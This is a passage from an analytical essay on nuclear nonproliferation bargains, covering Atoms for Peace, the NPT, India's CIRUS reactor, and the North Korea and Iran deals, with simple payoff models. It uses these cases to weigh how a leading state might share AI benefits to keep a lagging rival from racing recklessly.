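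President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and bomb material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. Any material the Soviet Union gave up could not then go into its bombs. NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes *International Nuclear Controls* (2021) trace the programme's original purpose to the fear of arsenals large enough to destroy most major American cities.

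The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, but it never held a large store of donated material, and both superpowers kept building bombs. The agency's main tasks became helping countries use nuclear technology (technical cooperation) and checking that nobody diverts civilian material or misuses civilian plants (safeguards). Brown's *Controlling the ‘Absolute Weapon’* describes the agency's purpose as reducing the incentives to pursue nuclear weapons.

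Suppliers mostly dealt with recipients directly, providing research reactors, fuel and training, and later power reactors. Some of the fuel was weapons-grade uranium, which Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, considers the most obvious excess of the period. Recipients promised to use these supplies only for peaceful purposes, and verification varied by agreement. They generally did not promise to forgo nuclear weapons, so a country that found its own uranium and built its own reactor could use them for any purpose.

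The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required more restraint than Atoms for Peace. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together, according to the NTI, a nuclear security non-profit. Under Article II, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires these members to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, including any they produce themselves. Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members that can help others develop it to do so, but it does not entitle any member to a particular reactor.

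The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 kept their weapons and promised in Article VI to negotiate disarmament. Any member may leave on three months' notice and keep the skills it has gained. Lee and Nacht (2020) count only five states outside the treaty, one of which joined and then withdrew.

### India's CIRUS reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor. The United States provided the heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The reactor, named CIRUS, started up near Bombay in 1960. India promised to use it for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not include international inspections.

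All uranium-fuelled reactors produce some plutonium, and reactors like CIRUS are well suited to making the kind that bombs need. India built its own plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor, as Matthew Fuhrmann's guest post *Iran’s Nuclear Program* for the Council on Foreign Relations recounts. The Indian government called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and so claimed to have kept its promise. Canada had warned India before the test that it did not read the promise that way.

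India had reasons to want a bomb, having lost a border war to China in 1962 and seen China test a bomb in 1964. But its programme was slow and failure would not have ruined the country, so India was not gambling for resurrection. The case still shows a problem with offering technology as a benefit, because the technology may also improve the recipient's chances if it breaks the terms.

In the running example, a benefit of 30 that disaster destroys only just keeps the laggard careful, by 37 to 35.7. Suppose the benefit consists of technology that raises the chance of victory on the reckless path from 21% to 25%, at the expense of ordinary defeat. The reckless path is now worth

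25 + 0.45 × 30 = 38.5,

and the laggard gambles again. If the technology also added four percentage points to the chance of victory on the careful path, that path would be worth 14 + 0.86 × 30 = 39.8, and the laggard would stay careful.

The supplier has to consider whether its help is more useful to a recipient that keeps the rules or to one that breaks them. Light water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, need enriched uranium, which most of their owners import. A supplier can cut off this fuel if the recipient starts making weapons. CIRUS could run on uranium that India had at home, so the suppliers could not cut off its fuel.

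### Suppliers attach conditions

*The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) shows that the exchange behind the NPT was closer to a threat for some important members, and that it came several years after the treaty. People often describe this exchange as a grand bargain in which states gave up the bomb in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament.

In 1969 President Nixon ordered officials not to engage in "arm twisting" of other countries over the treaty. His adviser Henry Kissinger secretly told Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify, in order to keep China unsure of Japanese intentions. India's nuclear test changed this policy. Five days later Kissinger announced a review, and American officials were soon trying to convince Italy and Japan that their supplies of nuclear fuel depended on ratification. Canada explicitly made uranium for Italy and reactors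 for South Korea conditional on joining. Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

In Italy and Japan, the test had strengthened those who wanted to delay ratification and keep the option of a bomb. Both countries could plausibly have decided not to ratify, so their cases are more informative than those of countries that had no interest in nuclear weapons. The supply of fuel was not the only consideration, but O'Mahoney judges it crucial.

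Suppliers kept tightening their conditions for sharing peaceful nuclear technology. From 1978 the United States exported it only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules, adopted the same condition in 1992.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, was associated with a higher risk. In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a similar link for IAEA technical cooperation on the fuel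 cycle, which covers making nuclear fuel and dealing with it after use.

Other researchers could not reproduce the pattern. According to Hymans, some of Philipp Bleek's models linked civilian help to a lower chance of acquiring weapons. Bleek did not believe the help caused this and suspected a missing variable. Alexander Montgomery found much the same and was more willing to accept the result.

Miller asked a narrower question: whether countries with nuclear power programmes are more likely to pursue weapons. He used yearly data on countries from 1954 to 2000. The last column below converts his percentages into numbers of cases.

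| | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Countries with nuclear energy look more than twice as likely as others to start a weapons programme if the count includes reactors under construction. But that comparison depends on four cases, including Iran, whose power programme was dormant when its weapons programme began.

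Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have both reactors and the means to build bombs. After Miller adjusted for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with reactors operating or under construction had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. The estimated effect of nuclear energy was negative in seven of his nine main models and statistically clear in none. These results are evidence against a large effect, but with so few cases they can't rule out a modest one.

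Civilian nuclear programmes did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Four of the nine countries that sought weapons alongside an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight that sought them without one. North Korea is counted in the second group but could defensibly be moved to the first, which would change the success rates to 50% with an energy programme and about 29% without one.

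Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than it first appears, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors such as CIRUS, though his figures still include India because it also had a power programme. Research reactors and training may make a bomb easier to build, while a large power industry may give a government reasons not to build one.

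### Why a power industry might restrain its owner

Part of Miller's explanation is that energy programmes attract attention. He looked at 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries pursuing weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 15% of the time when the country had power reactors operating or under construction, and 52% when it did not. Countries with energy programmes also faced American sanctions in 29% of the years they pursued weapons, compared with 9% for countries without such programmes.

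This extra attention did not make the assessments much more accurate. Overestimates rose from 15% to 48%, so the analysts mainly became more suspicious. Suspicion may discourage cheating, but a supplier that wrongly accuses a careful state may cut off the benefit that was keeping it careful.

Detection can nonetheless make a much smaller conditional benefit sufficient. In the running example, a benefit that only disaster destroys has to exceed 26.8. Suppose the supplier also withdraws the benefit whenever it discovers that the laggard took the reckless path, even if the laggard lost without causing a disaster. If discovery is certain, the reckless path is worth 21 whatever the benefit, and the careful path is worth 10 + 0.9L, so a benefit above 12.2 is enough. If the supplier discovers recklessness half the time, the benefit has to exceed about 16.8.

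The other restraint is dependence on imports. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their country's nuclear programme, most said that Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea also gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s, partly because, after the 1973 oil crisis, it feared losing reactors and fuel. Miller acknowledges that these are easy cases for his argument, because both governments relied on American protection and Washington also threatened to withdraw it.

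Sweden began its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to lay the foundation for a bomb. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and Swedish planners had found that reactors running on imported American fuel made more financial sense. Using the civilian programme for weapons would have put these supplies at risk, which was one of the reasons Sweden stopped pursuing a bomb.

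The people who would have to build a bomb may have their own reasons to refuse. Yugoslavia received generous civilian nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe when there were few controls. Hymans found that its scientists used their foreign contacts to find work abroad, or felt freer to object to the government's plans, which hastened the collapse of the nuclear programme. The ruler may have wanted a bomb, but the scientists had careers that did not depend on him. This reverses the situation at Barings, where the bank had reason to be careful but the trader did not. A benefit that reaches such scientists directly might restrain a government even if the government does not value it.

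### Who received the help, and who joined the treaty

Fuhrmann used the same set of agreements to study which countries receive civilian nuclear help, and found that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favour other democracies. A dangerous neighbour may make a country an attractive ally, and it also gives that country a reason to want a bomb.

This could create a correlation between civilian help and weapons programmes even if the help has no effect. Suppose that 10% of threatened states and 2% of other states start a weapons programme, with or without help. If 80% of recipients and 20% of non-recipients face a threat, then 8.4% of recipients will start a programme, compared with 3.6% of non-recipients. Help would appear to more than double the risk. Researchers can adjust for rivalries and past conflicts, but they have no data on governments'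 private intentions. Some governments also seek civilian help because they already want a bomb, as Sweden's did.

Selection may bias Miller's result in the other direction. Suppliers may refuse power reactors to countries they suspect, and a government hiding a weapons programme has reason to avoid the scrutiny that reactors bring. Israel, Iraq and North Korea all made progress towards weapons without a working nuclear energy industry. The countries that build one may therefore include many that never wanted weapons, which would make nuclear energy look safer than it is.

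Counting treaty members can similarly exaggerate what the offer of nuclear technology achieved. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) argues from case studies that the offer has been an effective way to persuade states to join the NPT and related agreements. Membership makes it harder to seek a bomb later, so in Gibbons's view the studies of proliferation risk overlook much of the good that supply has done. But a state that does not want nuclear weapons gives up the least by joining, and it would probably have done without them anyway.

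Case studies can partly answer this objection by showing what governments considered when they decided, but they cannot show how the offer would have worked on states determined to have a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so civilian technology was evidently not enough to persuade them.

### What the bargain could offer a rival

Most states that accepted the bargain were far from winning anything and were deciding whether a bomb would be worth the trouble. Many already had a superpower's protection. A moderate benefit could persuade such a state to forgo the bomb. Suppose civilian technology is worth 10 and disaster destroys it. In the running example, a state that values victory at only 20 would then get 11 from the careful path and 9.1 from the reckless one. The laggard, which values victory at 100, would get 19 and 25.9, so the same benefit would not keep it from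 choosing the reckless path.

Access to American nuclear technology offered the Soviet Union even less, since it was building its own reactors and became a supplier. It would not have given up the bomb to keep that access. It helped write the NPT, but the treaty restrained other countries and let it keep its arsenal. Its cooperation shows that rivals can agree to stop others from joining a race, which is much easier than agreeing to stop racing each other.

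The Baruch Plan is closer to an offer to a laggard, and its failure is discouraging, though a different offer might have worked. The plan would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb while the United States still had several, and the Soviets would have had only an American promise that this was temporary. Soviet scientists also had a good chance of building a bomb, and coming second still gave their country a way to deter an attack. If coming second in AI would be worth very little, as the running example assumes, a laggard might value a guaranteed benefit more than the Soviet government did in 1946, but it would also have more to fear from a broken promise.

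The countries that built bombs despite having civilian programmes show other ways the bargain can fail. According to Miller, France chose reactors that could make plutonium for weapons without foreign supplies, and the United States never threatened it with sanctions. India and Pakistan did face American sanctions in the late 1970s, but Washington waived them when it had other priorities in the region. South Africa's leaders believed that apartheid would keep sanctions in place even if they gave up the bomb. A threat to withdraw benefits gave France, India and Pakistan little reason to stop if they did not expect the United States to carry it out for long, and gave South Africa none if sanctions would continue anyway.

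Timing would also be difficult in a race. Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea came to depend on foreign nuclear supplies over years, as they planned their electricity systems around them, so they stood to lose those supplies when they had to choose whether to pursue nuclear weapons. A leading state that waits until its rival is desperate would have to create that dependence quickly, with a government that has strong reasons to avoid it. The United States faced a similar problem when it later offered North Korea and Iran benefits to stop nuclear programmes that were already under way.

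## Paying a rival state to stop a weapons programme

A state that is developing a weapon can offer to stop in return for payment. Its rival may agree because it would rather pay than face the weapon or fight to prevent it. The United States made such a deal with North Korea in 1994 and, together with five other powers, with Iran in 2015. Each deal held back the country's programme for several years before collapsing.

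### Why the recipient might keep its word

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) uses a bargaining model to explain why a state that takes the payments would not build the weapon anyway. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build, so a state that already receives nearly as much as it would get with the weapon has no reason to build it. The payer keeps paying because the state would start building if the payments stopped.

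A simplified version of the model gives the size of the payment. Suppose that each year two states divide something they both value, such as territory or trade. The recipient of the payment gets s a year without the weapon and w with it. Building the weapon takes a year and costs k. A gain next year is worth δ times as much as the same gain this year, where δ is a little below 1. The payer offers to raise the recipient's share to x a year as long as the recipient does not build the weapon.

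A recipient that keeps the deal gets x every year. If it cheats, it takes this year's x, pays k, and gets w in every later year. It keeps the deal if

x/(1 − δ) ≥ x − k + δw/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

x ≥ w − k(1 − δ)/δ.

The payment can therefore be somewhat smaller than the weapon's yearly value, because the recipient saves the cost of building. The payer also has an alternative, which is to give the recipient only s for one more year and then live with the weapon. Paying is at least as good for the payer if

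x ≤ (1 − δ)s + δw.

Some value of x satisfies both conditions only if k is at least δ(w − s).

Suppose the recipient gets 20 a year without the weapon and 40 with it, the weapon costs 60, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The recipient will keep the deal if it gets at least 33.3 a year, and the payer is willing to go up to 38, so they can agree.

If the weapon cost only 9, the recipient would need 39 a year and the payer would refuse. The recipient would then build the weapon and end up with a discounted total of 371. If the weapon cost 20, the recipient could get a deal at 37.8 a year, worth about 378 in total. A state can thus be better off when its own weapon is more expensive. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel, 2016) also reports this result.

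The payer may not need to pay. The other state does not build the weapon if it knows the payer would attack rather than accept it, or if building costs a great deal, above 180 in the example. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, points out that the model leaves out secret building, which would weaken the threat of attack.

Spaniel gives two reasons why states build weapons even when a deal could leave both sides better off. The first is a commitment problem. A state may expect to lose its ability to build later, and the payer would then have no reason to keep paying, so the state builds while it can. This problem is particularly serious for a laggard in AI, whose ability to threaten the leader may disappear once the leader has won. The second reason is that the payer may be unsure how close the other state is to a weapon, and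 gamble on an offer that turns out to be too small.

An AI race also differs from the model because a state saves money by skipping safety work, whereas the model's deal depends on the money saved by not building an expensive weapon. A leader would therefore need another reason to pay a laggard to stay careful, most likely to avoid the harm that an AI disaster would do to the leader itself. A leader that expected little harm from a disaster abroad would have little reason to pay.

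### Deals that depend on catching cheats

Secret building is central to the model in Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, in a chapter written with Muhammet Bas. The payer cannot see everything the other state does, and it enforces the deal by threatening to attack if it discovers cheating. The condition below applies when the payer knows that the programme has reached its last stage:

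[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × c ≥ λ × g.

Here λ is the chance that a cheating state completes the weapon in a given period, τ is the chance that the payer detects the cheating, c is the combined loss both sides would suffer in a war, and g is the power the weapon would bring.

The left side of the inequality is what the recipient puts at risk by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The payer can offer at most what the two states save by avoiding a war. The recipient loses this if the payer detects the cheating or if the recipient finishes the weapon, which the payer would notice. The inequality resembles the one in the running example, where the laggard weighs a higher chance of winning against the benefit it might lose.

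Suppose a war would cost 10% of what the two states are disputing, the weapon would shift 20% of it, and a cheating state would succeed 30% of the time. The deal holds if the payer detects cheating at least 43% of the time. If the chance of success were 50%, the payer would have to detect cheating every time. An advanced programme therefore needs much better inspection than a slow one.

A slow programme can also make a deal unenforceable, because the payer must be willing to carry out its threat of war. If the programme had only a 10% chance of success, a payer that expected to win a war 90% of the time, bore half the war's cost and had a δ of 0.9 would tolerate the programme rather than fight, so its threat could not enforce a deal. Coe finds more generally that no deal is possible in the model unless there would otherwise be some risk of war, because a deal can be funded only from the cost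 of war it avoids.

In a later article, Bas and Coe predict that deals are most likely when a programme is either rudimentary or seemingly close to success. Sanctions can enforce an early deal, while a late one relies on the threat of immediate conflict and must be more generous. They say the historical record of nuclear deals supports these predictions, but with so few programmes to study, this support can only be rough.

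### How detection changes the running example

In the running example, a leader can offer less than 26.8 if it withdraws the benefit when it detects recklessness. How much less depends on q, the chance of detection.

The careful path is still worth 10 + 0.9L, where L is the value of losing. A reckless laggard that loses without a disaster now keeps the benefit only if it escapes detection, so the reckless path is worth

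21 + 0.49 × (1 − q) × L,

and the laggard stays careful if

L > 11/(0.41 + 0.49q).

Setting q to 0, 0.5 and 1 gives the earlier figures of 26.8, 16.8 and 12.2.

Detection helps even more when the benefit would survive a disaster, as money in a bank account would. The reckless path is then worth 21 + 0.79 × (1 − q) × L, so the benefit L has to exceed 11/(0.11 + 0.79q).

| Chance of detection | Benefit needed if a disaster destroys it | Benefit needed if it survives a disaster |
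|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.8 | 100 |
| 25% | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| 50% | 16.8 | 21.8 |
| 75% | 14.1 | 15.7 |
| 100% | 12.2 | 12.2 |

If the benefit would survive a disaster, even a one-in-four chance of detection reduces the amount needed from 100 to 35.8. The amount might be even lower, because a disaster would probably reveal the recklessness that caused it.

False accusations further increase the benefit needed, because the laggard has less reason to be careful if it may lose the benefit anyway. If the leader detects half of all gambles but also wrongly punishes a careful laggard one time in five, the benefit needed rises from 16.8 to about 23.2.

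### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

North Korea in the early 1990s was closer to being a losing state than most countries that accept limits on nuclear technology. Its main backer, the Soviet Union, had collapsed, and its own economy was shrinking while South Korea's grew. It had a working reactor at Yongbyon and two larger ones under construction. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. American intelligence thought North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs.

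In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 used fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor. The rods held enough plutonium for around five nuclear weapons, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter then met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, and the United States and North Korea began the negotiations that led to the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994.

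North Korea agreed to freeze the three reactors and the plant that separated plutonium, and eventually to dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would build two light water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until the first one was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The two countries would also reduce trade barriers and move towards normal relations. North Korea did not have to let inspectors determine how much plutonium it had already produced until the reactor project was well advanced.

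The oil arrived, but often late. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. The United States did not lift major trade restrictions until 2000. Republicans had won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them opposed the deal and resisted paying for it.

IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed that the freeze held there. The fuel rods remained in sealed canisters, and North Korea produced no plutonium at the site for eight years. The inspectors had no general right to search elsewhere. When American officials suspected a secret nuclear site at Kumchang-ni, they had to negotiate a separate visit. The team that went in 1999 found empty tunnels.

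North Korea was meanwhile buying uranium enrichment technology through a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Enrichment is another way to make bomb material, and enrichment plants are easier to hide than reactors. In October 2002 American diplomats confronted the North Koreans and came away believing they had admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped delivering oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and began separating plutonium from the stored fuel rods. It first tested a bomb in October 2006 and had carried out six tests by September 2017. Several later agreements to halt the programme also broke down.

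Both sides had broken promises by the end. The United States delivered the most valuable benefits late or not at all, and North Korea secretly began a second route to the bomb. It is unclear how much the delays influenced that decision, since North Korea may have wanted a hedge anyway. In terms of the running example, North Korea had reason to doubt that it would receive the benefit, and it had a way to cheat that inspectors were unlikely to detect.

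The deal still achieved a lot. The two unfinished reactors could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, but they deteriorated during the freeze and North Korea never completed them. The freeze was otherwise easy to reverse, because North Korea kept the fuel rods and the plant to process them. This gave the United States a reason to keep paying, as in Spaniel's model, but also meant the programme could restart within months.

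### Iran before and after the American withdrawal

The 2015 agreement with Iran had much stricter verification. Before the agreement, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium, and enough enriched uranium for several bombs if processed further. American officials estimated that it could produce enough material for one bomb in two to three months.

Under the deal of July 2015, Iran cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100 and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. It agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, compared with the roughly 90% preferred for weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of this enriched uranium. It also removed the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium and filled it with concrete. These steps lengthened the estimated time needed to make material for a bomb to about a year. IAEA inspectors monitored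 the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. IAEA (2025) put the cost of verifying Iran's commitments and applying its wider inspection agreement at €10.4 million a year, which was low compared with the benefits involved.

The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had taken the required steps, and the other powers lifted their nuclear sanctions. Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars held abroad, and its oil exports roughly doubled. Many Western banks still stayed away, partly because other American sanctions remained. If Iran broke the terms, the agreement let any other participating power bring back United Nations sanctions without the risk of a veto.

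In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits, apart from small and brief excesses of heavy water. Trump objected to the deal's terms, because the limits expired and the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups.

Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, while European governments tried and mostly failed to preserve its trade. Iran exceeded the cap on its stockpile in July 2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching to 60%. It also reduced inspectors' access. President Biden's negotiations to restore the deal failed, partly because Iran wanted a guarantee that a later president would not withdraw, which Biden could not give.

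Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined the attack. By then Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The attacks destroyed one of Iran's three operating enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). The attacks also ended much of the IAEA's monitoring, and by November the agency had lost track of the stockpile.

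The return of UN sanctions in September 2025 did not restore inspectors' access. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran had agreed with the IAEA that month to resume inspections, then halted the arrangement when European governments reimposed the sanctions. The Europeans reimposed them because Iran would not cooperate fully with the IAEA, hold direct talks with the United States or account for its stockpile. But American sanctions had already taken away most of what Iran gained from the deal, so the Europeans had fewer benefits they could threaten to withdraw.

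On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a larger series of strikes on Iran. Their stated aims included regime change and damage to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). A conditional ceasefire followed on 8 April, and in June the United States and Iran reached a memorandum. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and it waived American sanctions but did not permanently end them. Chatham House's *The US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026) noted that the memorandum met almost all of Iran's demands but left its nuclear obligations undecided.

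Fighting resumed 15 days after the June agreement, according to Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reports that by November the United States and Iran were exchanging proposals through mediators but were deadlocked. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never resume enrichment. Iran would negotiate over the stockpile but refused to send it abroad, and Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if war resumed two months later. In October the IAEA still lacked access to key sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

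Iran complied with a well-verified deal and lost the benefit anyway. In the running example, doubt about payment greatly raises the benefit needed to keep the laggard careful. If the laggard sees only an even chance that the leader will pay, even if it stays careful, the careful path is worth 10 + 0.45L. With perfect detection, the reckless path is still worth 21, so the benefit L has to exceed 24.4, instead of 12.2 when payment is certain. That is close to the 26.8 needed when the leader always pays but detects nothing, so an unreliable payer loses most of the advantage of good inspections.

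CNAS (2019), a report from an American think tank, argues that the United States must make sure countries receive the benefits promised for nuclear restraint. It recommends that presidents consult Congress more closely so that deals have bipartisan support. This might have helped in both cases, since Congress never approved either agreement as a treaty, but consultation would not bind a later president determined to leave a deal.

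### Whether payment rewards racing

Paying a state to stop a weapons programme may encourage others to start one. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) describes how states use nuclear latency, the technical ability to build a bomb, to extract concessions. In 1975 the Central Intelligence Agency reviewed cases in which allies had done this to the United States. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had sought military help or firmer defence commitments, and Japan had bargained for the return of Okinawa. The agency expected more countries to do the same, and Volpe lists Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia among those that later made similar threats.

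A more advanced nuclear programme does not always give a state more leverage. The state has to convince its target both that it might build the bomb and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. As the programme advances, the threat to build becomes more believable, but the promise to stop becomes less so. According to Volpe, the best time to bargain is around when a state first becomes able to make bomb material. A state that wanted to be paid would therefore have a reason to advance that far, which is already dangerous.

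The prospect of a better offer later can also prevent an early deal. Bas and Coe find that if a state expects a generous deal once its programme is close to success, it will refuse a modest one now and continue its programme. In Coe's account, some states may pursue nuclear weapons mainly in the hope of a larger bribe. The payer could discourage this by refusing late deals, but once a programme is nearly finished, paying is better for both sides than fighting. Refusing then makes sense only if the payer cares about the example it sets for other states.

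The running example shows how large this incentive can be. Suppose the leader pays only those laggards that could take the reckless path, and just enough to keep them careful. A laggard without a reckless path gets 10 from the race. A laggard with one gets 34.1 if the leader detects no gambles, 25.1 if it detects half of them and 21 if it detects all of them. Acquiring the means to gamble is therefore worth up to 24.1 to a laggard when there is no detection, but only 11 when detection is certain.

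Tying payments to verified limits weakens the incentive without removing it. The remaining 11 is again the bargaining premium. Benson and Wen (2012) reach a compatible result in a model of nuclear arming. In their model, inspections usually make peace and non-proliferation more likely, but a state can extort as much under inspection as it could by keeping its programme ambiguous. Such a state therefore has a good reason to accept inspectors, but inspection alone does not stop extortion.

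The historical evidence that payments create new programmes is weaker than the theoretical argument. In Volpe's cases, governments bargained with technology they had often developed for other reasons, and he accepts that states do not build expensive nuclear projects merely to trade them away. Spaniel (2019) writes in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* that more than five times as many states could build nuclear weapons as have done so. He credits agreements with the difference, which seems too generous because many of the states that abstained may never have wanted the bomb. Still, if payments strongly encouraged states to pursue nuclear weapons, more of them would probably have tried.

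Sanctions may be part of the reason. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* argues that the threat of American sanctions deters states that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. Since the late 1970s, only insulated regimes have started them. A state thinking of starting a programme to get a payment has to weigh the chance of years of sanctions before the payment comes. Sanctions threatened by the leader in AI would be less of a deterrent to a large rival that did not depend on the leader.

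Paying early reduces the problem because a state with little capability has little to bargain with. In *Atomic Inducements*, Volpe (2017) proposes that the United States buy out its allies' plans for enrichment and plutonium separation before they build the facilities. He expects this to work better with newcomers such as Saudi Arabia or Jordan than with Japan or South Korea, which have mature programmes. He also considers moral hazard a serious risk, since countries might announce plans for technology they do not want.

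The leader could offer the same benefit to every country that accepts verified limits, whether or not it has threatened to race. A country would then gain nothing by acquiring the means to gamble. This would be expensive because most of the money would go to countries that were never going to race. A benefit small enough to offer everyone might also be too small to stop the one laggard that would otherwise race.

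## Proposals to share the gains of advanced AI with the country that comes second

The United States gave North Korea fuel oil and Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on their nuclear programs. The leader in an AI race could offer its rival something larger, a share of what the winner gains from the technology. Researchers and company executives have proposed many ways to share these gains since 2020. Most would help poorer countries or reward allies. A few would include a rival, but no government appears to have made a rival such an offer.

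### Sharing with poorer countries

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute GovAI, sorts the proposals by what would be shared. A leading country could share the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people. It could share access to finished systems, for instance by subsidising their use abroad. Or it could share the money, through company pledges, taxes, aid or a global fund.

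Sharing computing power and knowledge of training methods could improve a laggard's odds on the reckless path, as the reactor technology did in the version of the running example based on India. Money paid after the race can't help anyone win it, but the laggard has to trust the leader to pay. The effect of sharing access to models and chips would fall somewhere in between, depending on the terms.

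In their report, Dennis and colleagues focus mostly on sharing with low- and middle-income countries. They give three reasons for sharing: to support economic growth in those countries, to give them more control over their own technology, and to serve the foreign-policy interests of the leading countries. The third reason includes calming a dangerous race, which Clare, Manning and Dennis describe in their summary of the report as reducing the perceived costs of "losing". China was a middle-income country in 2023 by the World Bank definition the report uses, but the report treats it as one of the two leading AI states.

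One worry in the report is that sharing may be redundant, because companies want to sell AI abroad anyway. Such trade would benefit a laggard. If it left the laggard with 15 after a defeat, and a disaster would end it, the leader would have to add only 11.8 to reach the 26.8 needed to keep the laggard from gambling.

A leading state could also use the benefits to coerce a country that had come to depend on them, so a rival government might turn them down.

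Some sharing could make a race worse. According to Clare and colleagues, people now associated with the Trump administration have stressed the value of spreading American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence. The countries that received it would gain, but a rival shut out of those markets would get less from coming second.

The best-known proposal for sharing money is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. The promise costs little at that point, because the company will probably never earn that much. The money would go to humanity in general, so a laggard's government would have no particular claim to it.

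The Windfall Clause also sets no conditions on how any country behaves. If a laggard's recklessness caused a disaster that wiped out the company's profits, the laggard would lose its payments. If the disaster struck only the laggard, the payments would continue as an unconditional floor.

### Offers to allies and rivals

In "Chips for Peace" (2024), O'Keefe proposed a coalition led by the United States and its allies, which control much of the supply of advanced AI chips. Members would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting these commitments. The offer is conditional, since a country that refused to regulate would face the controls, but it mainly gives countries that were not trying to win the race a reason to join.

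Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI and use it for military superiority. The coalition would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Its rivals would become isolated and would eventually do better to accept the same bargain, giving up the competition in return for the benefits.

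In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that it would win decisively. They would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits of AI and a promise of non-interference. One of his reasons was to avoid a last-ditch attempt to sabotage Western projects, which is close to the problem of gambling for resurrection.

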